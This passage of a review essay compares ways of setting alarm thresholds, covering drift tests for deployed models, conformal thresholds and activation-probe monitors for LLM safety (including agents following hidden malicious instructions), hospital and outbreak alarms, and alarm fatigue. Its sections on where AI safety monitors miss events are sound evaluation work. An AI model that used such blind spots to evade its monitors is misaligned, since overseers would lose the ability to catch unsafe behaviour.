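Timans and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers and on a model of naval gas turbines whose compressors gradually wore out. In one experiment, a growing share of the images came from a dataset unlike the classifier's training data. They accepted an error rate of 10% and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and ran the experiment 50 times.

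A simple running average of the errors followed the true error rate well but raised too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within the promised rate and raised the alarm sooner than the other methods with the same guarantee, though later than the running average. It works under any pattern of change, but it needs the correct answer after every decision, which many hospitals and companies learn late or never.

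*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs fewer such labels. At each step, the monitor receives 16 answers, only one of which has a correct label. A second model grades all 16, and the monitor uses the labelled answer to correct that model's average bias. The guarantee therefore holds even if the second model grades badly, although detection then takes longer.

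In a test with a small language model, the questions became harder at step 200, and the model's average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor, which also used a second model's grades of unlabelled answers, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the labelled answers. It therefore needed about 30 fewer labels, but the second model had to grade some 7,500 unlabelled answers. The false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. With GPT-4.1, a more capable second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

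Much of the delay comes from monitoring an average since the start, which responds more slowly the longer the model has been working well. If the same change had come at step 2,000 instead of 200, the average would have taken about 800 steps to pass the permitted level rather than 80, even with perfect labels.

*Who Drifted* (2026) studies systems where one language model grades another's output, and compares an always-valid test with the common practice of repeating a conventional test over a rolling window. On two datasets without drift, the conventional test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of runs, while the always-valid test did so in 3%. The always-valid test detected between 83% and 100% of the drifts that the experimenters introduced. A method related to the CUSUM, with a threshold tuned on earlier data, also kept its false-alarm rate but missed a subtle drift towards more lenient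 grading.

### Calibrating a threshold on labelled examples

Labels often arrive too late for language model safety monitors, which must be able to stop a model while it is still writing. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) therefore use labels only before monitoring begins. A separate model scores the safety of each part of an answer as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a threshold.

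They set the threshold by conformal risk control. Suppose the user has *n* answers known to be safe, and a candidate threshold would flag *k* of them. The method chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the permitted share of safe answers with a false alarm. With 99 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next safe answer as if it too would be flagged, which allows for the small sample.

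This promise holds on average over all the sets of examples the user might have collected. A particular set can still give a threshold that causes too many false alarms, just as a particular baseline can on a control chart. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share of possible sets. The stricter version needs more examples and catches fewer unsafe answers. Either version can limit missed warnings instead of false alarms.

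They tested both simple thresholds on mathematics solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by the much weaker Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. They compared the thresholds with e-valuator, a sequential test that learns how scores develop in correct and incorrect solutions. Both thresholds kept their promised false-alarm rates. The always-valid version of e-valuator exceeded its promised rate on Mistral's solutions when that rate was set at 5% and at 10%. Its guarantee assumes that the user knows how scores behave in correct and incorrect solutions, but e-valuator had to estimate this from examples.

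The simple thresholds flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through, earlier than e-valuator did, but e-valuator caught more of them. The delays are not fully comparable because each monitor's delays cover only the solutions it caught, so a monitor that misses the hard cases can look faster.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical method. The false-alarm guarantee holds whether the scores are good or poor, but when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with Mistral's own confidence in each word, the share of incorrect solutions detected at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

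The table compares what the main methods promise and what they assume.

| Method | What it limits | Labels it needs | Change it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart with estimated limits | Average frequency of false alarms | None, but the baseline must be free of faults | None while in control |
| Threshold adjusted after each reading | Long-run rate of all alarms | None | Any change within a bounded range |
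| Betting test | Chance of ever giving a false alarm | The correct answer after each decision | Any change that keeps the error rate acceptable |
| Conformal risk control | Share of safe cases with a false alarm | A set of labelled examples beforehand | None between the examples and later use |

### When the assumptions fail

An always-valid test can fail completely if its assumptions are wrong. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applies several such tests to real streams of forecasts. One group of detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold the researchers tried, because the forecasts violated the assumption behind the false-alarm guarantee. The system's automatic response to the alarms then made its forecasts worse. The paper recommends that anyone who reports such a guarantee also count the alarms on data known to be clean and check whether the readings depend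 on one another.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found a similar gap in monitors that use a language model's internal activity. The monitors had to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it was working on. Gao set thresholds on 100 safe cases so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of such cases would trigger an alarm. On new cases, two of the monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, the monitor with the 18.7% rate would have had only about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

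The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. A monitor may check an agent many times during a single task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40.1% chance of at least one. Gao notes that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. In the malicious-instruction test, Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, so the results do not give the false-alarm rate for a single attempt.

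Repeated attempts do not replace independent examples either. To certify a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a user needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because a monitor with a true rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of raising no alarms on all 59. For a rate of 10%, the minimum is 29. In a test with agents that used a web browser, Gao had only 23 such cases, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms.

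## What direct comparisons have measured

In Gao's browser test, the monitor raised no alarms, so it gave no false alarms but also caught no attacks. A comparison of thresholds therefore needs both the false-alarm rate and the number of real events each threshold catches. Researchers can measure both by running several thresholds on the same recordings.

### Personal limits on a surgical ward

van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, did this for 39 patients recovering from surgery in Amsterdam. A patch on the chest measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes. Under the standard rule, an alarm went off after seven readings in a row, or about 14 minutes, outside fixed limits such as 40 and 120 heartbeats a minute. The patients had 18 adverse events during monitoring, including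 pneumonia, wound infections and a blood clot in the lung. An event counted as having an early warning if an alarm that it could explain went off in the 24 hours before the diagnosis.

The researchers then replayed the recordings under other rules.

| Rule | Events with an early warning | Alarms per patient per day | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard limits | 39% | 0.49 | 59% |
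| Limits from the patient's first 24 hours | 56% | 1.81 | 83% |
| Alarm on the trend over four hours | 50% | 3.47 | 94% |
| Standard limits with a longer delay | 33% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Best combination of adjustments | 61% | 0.59 | 70% |

Personal limits gave early warning of ten events instead of seven, but also produced about 220 more alarms over the 167 patient-days of recordings. On a ward with 30 such patients, alarms would rise from 15 to 54 a day.

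The researchers set these personal limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the patient's first 24 hours of readings for each vital sign, and kept them fixed for the rest of the stay. A later deterioration could not shift the limits, so the result is evidence about individual baselines, not moving ones. The trend rule is closer to a moving baseline because it uses only the change in readings over the past four hours. It gave fewer early warnings than the personal limits did, and nearly twice as many alarms.

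Percentile limits cause alarms even in stable patients. If the distribution of a patient's heart rate stays the same, about 2% of readings, or 14 of the 720 taken each day, fall outside the limits. Readings from the first day after an operation may also be a poor baseline, because surgery itself raises heart rate, breathing rate and temperature.

A rule with more alarms will also coincide with more events by luck. If alarms came at random at a rate of *r* per patient per day, the chance of at least one in any 24-hour period would be

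$$1 - e^{-r}.$$

At the standard rule's rate of 0.49 alarms a day, this benchmark is 39%, the same as the share of events that had an early warning. At the personal limits' rate of 1.81 alarms a day, it is 84%, well above the 56% they achieved. The benchmark is strict, because real alarms cluster in a few patients and van Rossum and colleagues counted only alarms that the event could explain. But the personal limits produced nearly four times as many alarms for three more early warnings, which is weak evidence that they are a better standard.

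The best combination raised the upper limits for four days after surgery, raised those for heart and breathing rate further during the day, and required 12 abnormal readings in a row instead of seven. It did not use personal limits. Each change alone reduced the number of alarms and cut early warnings to 33%. Together they produced more alarms and more early warnings than the standard rule, which is odd because all three make an alarm harder to trigger.

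van Rossum and colleagues say only that the benefit of each change depends on the rest of the algorithm. One possible mechanism is that the system, after an alarm, stays silent about that vital sign until five readings in a row have been normal. A higher limit can break one long abnormal spell into several. A new alarm may then fall within the 24 hours before the diagnosis, where the standard rule sounded only once, earlier on.

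The researchers also picked this combination from all possible combinations using the same 18 events. It gave early warning of 11 events, four more than the standard limits did. If two equally good rules differed on four events, one would do better on all four by chance one time in eight.

### Later ward studies

Aagaard and colleagues later compared thresholds on the same recordings in a much larger study of 1,077 patients, but every threshold was fixed. Traditional limits on heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen had C-statistics between 0.47 and 0.50 for serious events in general. The best limits they found reached 0.51, barely better than chance.

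They also compared each patient's last 12 hours before an event with the preceding 12 hours, and time spent outside the limits did not distinguish the two periods. That is discouraging for personal baselines, which can help only if a patient's readings change before the event.

Some limits did better for particular kinds of event. A heart rate above 104 for at least 36 minutes had a C-statistic of 0.82 for respiratory complications that occurred during monitoring. The researchers chose this limit from thousands of candidates and tested it on the same patients, so it needs to be confirmed in other patients.

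A small study of CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that can set off a dangerous inflammatory reaction, gives more support to personal baselines. *Hospital Is Not the Home* describes 28 patients who wore a monitor as a "black box" while nurses gave their usual care. An alarm set at the patient's baseline temperature plus two standard deviations would have detected the warning changes a median of 184 minutes before the nurses did. A fixed temperature limit gained only 22 minutes, and its specificity was not significantly higher. If the two alarms had similar specificity, the personal baseline gave earlier warning without a higher false alarm rate, but 28 patients are too few to be confident of that.

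Combining the vital signs into one score has shown no clear advantage over separate limits for each. Van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, studied 46 surgical patients at another Dutch hospital. Separate limits produced two alarms per patient per day and gave early warning of 87% of complications. An hourly score at its most sensitive setting produced as many alarms but gave early warning of only 80%. A stricter setting reduced the alarms to 1.2 per patient per day, but it gave early warning of only 67% of complications, and the share of false alarms fell only from 85% to 83%.

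Other studies report how many alarms they removed but not how many of those were real warnings. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) reviewed 26 studies of four ward monitoring systems. In one study, filters cut the median from 137 alarms per patient per day to 19. In another, four rounds of changes with staff feedback reduced the average to 2.3. Neither study reported the effect on sensitivity and specificity.

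*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that adjusting heart and breathing rate limits in intensive care by about 15% removed up to 43% of the alarms that needed no action. This figure has the same gap, since wider limits would remove some alarms whether or not those limits suited the individual patient.

Two recent randomised trials concern patient monitoring, but neither compares ways of setting alarm limits. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (2026) found that patients spent less time with low blood oxygen under continuous monitoring than with occasional checks. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025) describes a trial that will assign 200 patients to monitoring with or without alerts.

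### Outbreaks, simulated and real

Noufaily and colleagues compared disease surveillance methods with very different baselines. They created 16 artificial series that resemble English health data, from telephone calls about diarrhoea to visits for heat stroke, and simulated each one 100 times. They added an outbreak of about three weeks to the last 49 weeks of every simulation, and repeated the test with four outbreak sizes.

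The table gives each method's mean specificity and the equivalent number of days with false alarms in a year without outbreaks. EARS-NB is a variant of EARS that fits a statistical model for counts.

| Method | Data | Mean specificity | False-alarm days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | Seven-day totals | 0.981 | 7 |
| EARS-NB | Seven-day totals | 0.969 | 11 |
| RAMMIE, with a trend | Daily counts | 0.953 | 17 |
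| EARS C1 | Seven-day totals | 0.922 | 28 |
| EARS C2 | Seven-day totals | 0.834 | 61 |
| EARS C3 | Seven-day totals | 0.812 | 69 |

If the 16 series are typical, an agency that analyses 12,000 series every day would get about 2,000 false alarms a day from C2 and about 230 from Farrington Flexible.

Of the three methods with the highest specificity, RAMMIE detected the most outbreaks, typically two or three days before the others. C1 and C2 were the fastest overall, although RAMMIE nearly matched them except on the smallest outbreaks. Farrington Flexible missed the most outbreaks, especially small ones, but it had the highest daily sensitivity, meaning it raised alarms on the largest share of outbreak days.

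On this evidence, RAMMIE is a better choice than C2, since it was about as fast with far fewer false alarms. The study doesn't show whether RAMMIE is better than Farrington Flexible, because RAMMIE gave two and a half times as many false alarms and might have lost its lead in detection under a stricter limit. Some of those false alarms may have been reasonable, since Noufaily and colleagues added a seasonal epidemic of varying size and date to the series modelled on influenza-like illness, but counted alarms about it as false.

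The form of the data affected the ranking too. RAMMIE ran on daily counts, while EARS and Farrington Flexible ran on moving totals of the last seven days. A seven-day total removes the weekly pattern, but it also makes a sudden rise stand out less. If daily counts are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of a seven-day total is √7 σ, about 2.6σ. A one-day jump of 3σ is therefore only 1.1 standard deviations of the total. But a raised total stays high for days, which helps to explain why Farrington Flexible kept signalling once it had found an outbreak.

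The totals also distort the limits for C1 and C2. Successive totals share six of their seven days, so they differ little from each other. If daily counts are independent with standard deviation σ, seven successive totals typically have a standard deviation of about 1.6σ, compared with 2.6σ for totals in the long run. The limits are therefore nearly 40% too close to the baseline mean.

The guard band makes this worse. C2's baseline is two days older than C1's, so the totals have more time to drift from it. Today's total typically differs from the baseline mean by 3.0σ for C2 and 2.4σ for C1, but the estimated spread is the same for both, which probably explains much of C2's higher false-alarm rate. EARS would have avoided this problem on daily counts, but the weekly pattern would have affected it, so its poor result here does not show how it performs in daily use.

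*Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* (Nekorchuk, Gebrehiwot and colleagues, 2021) used real cases from 47 districts of Ethiopia, where malaria doubled in 2019 after years of decline. The EARS variants caught between 80% and 100% of that year's surges, but only 25% to 40% of their alarms coincided with one. The best settings of Farrington Flexible exceeded 70% on both measures.

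Frequent alarms can catch many surges by chance, so Nekorchuk and colleagues also generated random alarms at several rates. All the real methods did better than these. However, the study's design favored the Farrington method. The researchers tried 204 versions of it and only 12 of EARS, which gave Farrington more chances to score well. They also defined a surge with a rule that allowed for the season and the falling trend, much as the Farrington method does.

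### The same baseline with three limits

The drift tests in *KAISEN* changed only the alarm limit. The monitor checked a simulated clinical risk model after each window of 1,200 patients. It calculated the difference in the model's error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance, and tracked that difference on a CUSUM chart. The baseline came from eight windows and then stayed fixed. An artificial drift began at window 20 of 40. The 48 runs covered 16 diseases in each of three simulated cohorts.

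| Limit, in standard deviations | Drifts detected | Mean delay, in windows | False alarms | Windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

Raising the limit from its lowest setting to its highest removed four-fifths of the false alarms, but the monitor detected three fewer drifts. The mean delay also nearly doubled, so a degraded model scored about 1,700 more patients before an alarm. That mean excludes the drifts the monitor missed. If each miss is counted as a delay of 20 windows, the length of the rest of the run, the mean delay is 4.2 windows at the lowest limit and 6.4 at the highest.

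With the limit at six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed drifts came from another, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed drifts did not occur within any single cohort.

The missed drifts were in the cohort whose noisy baseline gave it the highest limit. The monitor set each limit by multiplying the standard deviation of the baseline by a constant, so it treated all the noise as normal variation. A rule designed to give every cohort the same false-alarm rate has to do this, because noisy readings would cross a lower limit more often. As a result, the monitor is least sensitive where a drift is already hardest to see. Changing the constant can't reduce the noise itself, but using larger windows of patients should.

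In the cohort with the false alarms, the baseline means were lower and less consistent. The mean of eight such readings is typically off by about 0.018, more than three times the CUSUM's allowance of 0.005. A baseline that is too low by chance therefore makes the running total rise even when nothing has changed.

### Long conversations with language models

Adjusting a limit does not help if the monitored quantity does not respond to the danger. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B in 100-turn conversations. None of them was among the strongest models of late 2026. Each turn changed a record, such as a budget or a warehouse's stock, and asked a question with an exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions stayed easy.

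A deployed monitor would not have the correct answers, so Şenol examined three signals that do not require them. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree. Coherence is high when the steps of an explanation do not contradict one another, and stability is how similar repeated explanations are. The monitor averaged each signal over a sliding window, usually of 20 turns.

None of the three measures, stability, coherence and consistency, gave a reliable warning before accuracy fell. GPT-4o mini's accuracy dropped from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, stability rose slightly to 0.98, and coherence fell by only 0.07 to 0.47. A model can still reason coherently from a wrong stock figure. Consistency fell by 0.15 to 0.64, but most of that decline came after accuracy had already fallen, and between turns 6 and 15 consistency rose while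 accuracy halved.

A windowed monitor would have failed anyway, because the decline began at the first turn, before the window could fill, and left no healthy period from which to take a baseline. The conversations of constant difficulty were meant to show how often the monitor gave false alarms, but they collapsed as well.

Şenol removed this early collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the record at every turn, which left only planned changes in difficulty. For Llama, an alarm on coherence then went off in 11 of 18 conversations with a planned change, but also in 6 of 12 without one. For Gemma, the figures were 16 of 18 and 3 of 12.

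Two CUSUM charts, one for coherence and one for accuracy, used the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline. The coherence chart gave at most one false alarm in 12 conversations per model, but it detected only five to eight of the 18 changes. The accuracy chart detected 13 to 15, but it gave three false alarms in 12 conversations for Llama. When both charts gave alarms, the coherence alarm came a median of 27 turns later for Llama and 10 turns later for Gemma. GPT-4o mini was the only model for which the coherence alarm came first in most of these conversations (three of five).

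A single conversation also contains too little data, even for a monitor that knows every right answer. Suppose the monitor averages the results of the last *W* turns in *m* conversations, and accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$. If the results are independent, the smallest drop it can detect with probability β, at a false-alarm probability of α, is about

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}},$$

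where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with the probability in its subscript. Take an initial accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. The smallest detectable drop is then 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for 18.

Those figures are for a single check. If a monitor checks after every turn from 34 to 100, the drop it can detect in one conversation rises to 38 points. The planned changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points, so averaging over many conversations would help more than a better threshold.

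### Holding the false-alarm rate equal

Any monitor can reduce its alarms by detecting fewer events. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) therefore sets the systems it compares to the same sensitivity before counting their alarms. Researchers can also set every rule to the same alarm rate and count the events each one detects.

Tokars and colleagues compared variants of C2 by setting each one's alarm threshold at the value its test statistic exceeded on 1% of days. In military clinics with four to six visits a day for the monitored symptom, the original C2 needed a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations instead of the usual 3. They then added cases to each day in turn and measured how often this triggered an alarm.

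| Version of C2 | Detected in military clinics | Detected in emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day baseline, minimum standard deviation of 0.2 | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| Minimum raised to 1 | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Baseline also lengthened to 28 days | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Weekends also given their own baseline | 77.0% | 60.5% |

All versions raised alarms on 1% of days, so these gains come from better estimates of what is normal, not from a looser threshold. In the military clinics, where weekends are quiet, using separate baselines for weekends added 15 points, which clearly shows a baseline improving a monitor. However, the extra cases lasted only one day, so the test could not show how quickly each baseline would absorb an outbreak that lasted for weeks.

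Watkins and colleagues tested detection methods on outbreaks that epidemiologists had identified in real records of Ross River virus. At about one false alarm every 200 days, C1 detected 53% of the outbreaks. A CUSUM whose baseline was also seven days long detected 87%, and lengthening its baseline to 28 days raised this to 100%. Most of the improvement over C1 therefore came with the change to a CUSUM, which also used a distribution suited to counts.

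The best setting can depend on the chosen false-alarm rate. The 28-day CUSUM caught the most outbreaks within their first week when the rate was one false alarm every 200 days, but the seven-day version caught the most when it was one every 1,000 days.

Even when two rules raise alarms at different rates, one is clearly better if it detects more events with fewer alarms. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (2025) compares a score for frail older patients with the standard national score. At its stricter setting, the geriatric score raised 773 alerts, compared with 879 for the national score, and caught 40% of clinical events, compared with 36%. At its looser setting, it caught 52% but raised 1,291 alerts, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of a more sensitive threshold.

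The best combination on the Amsterdam ward also beat the personal limits, giving more early warnings with a third as many alarms. The personal limits gave more early warnings than the standard limits but also more alarms, so neither was better on both measures. The three limits in *KAISEN* share one baseline, so choosing between them only trades false alarms against missed warnings.

*KAISEN* recommends choosing a target false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating the limit on uneventful data from the population the monitor will serve, and recalibrating when that population changes. A comparison can follow the same steps, then measure detections and delays on separate data, counting missed events in the delays. Such a comparison needs a lot of uneventful data. Şenol calculates that a monitor that raises no alarm in 12 uneventful conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 22%,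 at 95% confidence.

A fair test on the Amsterdam patients would widen the personal limits until they also gave 0.49 alarms a day, then count how many of the 18 events still had an early warning. Van Rossum and colleagues tried two wider pairs of percentiles, but they chose between the settings using a score that weighed early warnings against alarms, rather than matching the alarm rate.

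## Do fewer alarms make people respond better?

An early warning helps only if someone hears it, believes it and acts in time. Supporters of the fifth view therefore argue that better sensors, fewer useless alarms and a clear procedure for responding to alarms matter more than how a monitor calculates its threshold.

Whether they are right depends on how people respond. The share of real emergencies in which an alarm leads to help is roughly

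$$\text{share helped} = s \times r \times e,$$

where *s* is the monitor's sensitivity, *r* is the share of true alarms that staff act on in time, and *e* is the share of those actions that work. Take the two ward scores that Romero-Brufau and colleagues compared, one with 85% sensitivity and 16 calls a day, the other with 70% sensitivity and six. If staff act on 70% of the first score's true alarms, they must act on 85% of the second's to help as many patients. If fewer calls do not change their response at all, the quieter score helps 18% fewer patients.

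A monitor that sounds fewer alarms saves staff time. But those who claim it also makes patients safer usually assume that people pay more attention to alarms when fewer of them are false.

### False alarms and needless ones

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at one San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. About 85% were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, which came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

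Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms, each for one of six serious heart rhythm disturbances, against the full heart tracing and other signals such as blood pressure. They judged 88.8% to be false, meaning the heart was not doing what the monitor reported. Even a patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm.

Even a true alarm may need no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment, and only the remaining 12 or so were for episodes that needed it.

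False alarms and needless true ones waste the same amount of time but have different remedies. A monitor that misreads the heart needs a better signal or algorithm, while one that correctly reports something harmless needs a different limit, a delay or no alarm at all. Many studies call both kinds "nonactionable", so their totals do not show which remedy would help.

Better thresholds are one of the remedies that Drew and colleagues propose for reducing the number of alarms. They list badly chosen limits among the causes, and want monitors to prompt staff to adjust them for each patient. Several of their other remedies don't involve thresholds. The monitors sometimes miscounted heartbeats because the signal was weak in some of the electrical views of the heart, even though it was clear in another, so the researchers recommend using all the available views. They would also limit alarms for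 atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, to its start and end.

The usual evidence that excess alarms kill people comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. It received reports of 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and 2012, of which 80 ended in death. Li, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses*, describe all 98 as related to alarm fatigue, but the Joint Commission attributed them to several problems in its 2013 alert. Staff had wrongly turned alarms off in 36 cases, and 30 involved a missing or inadequate alarm system. Fatigue can lead staff to turn alarms off, but it cannot explain why an alarm was missing. Hospitals also reported these events voluntarily, so the count is a poor measure of how common they are.

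Recent reviews show that nurses find alarms exhausting. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*. In one of those studies, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and the review included studies regardless of their quality.

Self-reported fatigue may also reflect more than alarms. Li and colleagues surveyed 582 nurses in Inner Mongolia and placed 15% of them in a high-fatigue group. Fatigue scores varied with the nurses' health, the emotional demands of their work and whether they had children. Surprisingly, 31% of those who worked one to four night shifts a month were in the high-fatigue group, compared with 11% of those who worked seven or more. Exhausted nurses may avoid night shifts, but a survey taken at one point in time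 cannot test that. The survey also did not count the alarms each nurse heard, so it cannot show whether fewer would have helped.

### Response times in real hospitals

Records of what staff do are better evidence than what staff say they do. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical alarms, for problems such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms, for emergencies such as a stopped heart, and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones, for problems such as moderately low blood oxygen.

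The median response time for high-severity alarms rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For low-severity alarms, it rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour. Technical alarms alone varied from about 100 an hour at 5 am to 350 an hour in the afternoon. That 250-alarm difference corresponds to a delay of about two seconds for high-severity alarms, but 52 seconds for low-severity ones, or 40% of the usual time. When there are more alarms, staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious ones and let the others wait.

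These figures do not show that the alarms caused the delay, because busy hours bring more patients and work as well as more alarms. Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button, which they can do without helping the patient. A low-severity alarm goes quiet by itself once the reading returns to normal but still needs confirmation, so some of the long delays were probably harmless. If years of alarms have slowed the staff at all hours, comparing busy and quiet hours will not reveal it.

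The interviews in the same study point to a problem that changing the thresholds can't solve. Nobody was assigned to watch the central monitors, and most of the 20 staff interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that when the nurse was away, the others might not react because each thought it was someone else's problem.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used video to measure how long 36 nurses took to reach the patient. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. The more of these alarms nurses had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next one.

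Their larger study in 2017, which covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, did not confirm that result. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), almost all the alarms were valid but only 50 were critical, or about one in 235. Nurses reached those patients in about a minute on average. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours was not associated with response time, but other factors were. The table gives Bonafide and colleagues' estimates of typical response times, adjusted for the other factors.

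| Factor | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Other: 10.4 minutes |
| Patients per nurse | One: 3.5 minutes | Two or more: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 minutes | No: 10.7 minutes |
| Family at the bedside | No: 6.3 minutes | Yes: 11.7 minutes |
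| Time into the shift | Hour 2: 6.1 minutes | Hour 8: 14.1 minutes |

Much of this pattern looks like good judgement. Nurses responded faster when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm, when the patient had recently needed help, or when no relative was there to call for help. A slow average response to thousands of needless alarms is therefore not in itself dangerous. The slower response late in the shift is more worrying, because a patient's condition does not depend on how long the nurse has been working.

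Bonafide and colleagues suggested that exposure to alarms over months or years might matter more than exposure over two hours. New nurses responded faster, which fits that idea, but they may also respond quickly because they are less sure which alarms they can safely leave. If long exposure is the cause, a quieter week may do little to restore attention. In either case, giving each nurse fewer patients might help more than a new alarm limit, although this study cannot prove it.

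### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms change how people behave in the laboratory. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task to do while alarms sounded, and made 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to that share, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Because the experimenters controlled the alarms' reliability, they could attribute the difference in behaviour to it.

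If nurses also matched their response rate to the share of alarms that are real, the gain from fewer false alarms would be large. In the example of the hourly monitor, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raised that share from 8% to 47%, so nurses would go from answering one true alarm in 12 to answering almost half. But participants in such experiments often have little information beyond the alarm's record. A nurse can look at the patient, read the tracing and recognise the sound of a lethal-rhythm alarm, and so can ignore most false alarms and still answer the true ones.

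Air traffic controllers also have information besides the alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they left true warnings unanswered or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

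Members of the public have much less information to help them judge a tornado warning. Around three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different recent false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado follows. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, after adjustment for tornado strength and other differences.

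That is the best-known evidence that crying wolf leads to deaths, and it measures the outcome that matters most. But nobody assigned false warnings to places at random. Storms that are hard to forecast could produce more false warnings and also be more dangerous in ways the researchers did not measure. Simmons and Sutter also could not see whether fewer people had taken shelter, as the cry-wolf explanation requires.

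Surveys disagree about whether people respond less to warnings where false alarms are more common. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to report protecting themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such link. In both studies, people's impression of how many local warnings were false bore no clear relation to the actual figure. It is hard to see how the ratio could change people's behaviour if they have little idea what it is, although a few memorable false warnings might have an effect that such averages miss.

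To test whether fewer false alarms restore attention in hospitals, researchers would need to randomly assign some wards a lower alarm load, then compare how quickly staff respond to true emergencies on those wards and the others. Those emergencies are rare. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, Bonafide's team found 50 critical alarms in more than 500 hours of video, or about one every ten hours. A trial would need far more video, or a way to plant realistic test alarms.

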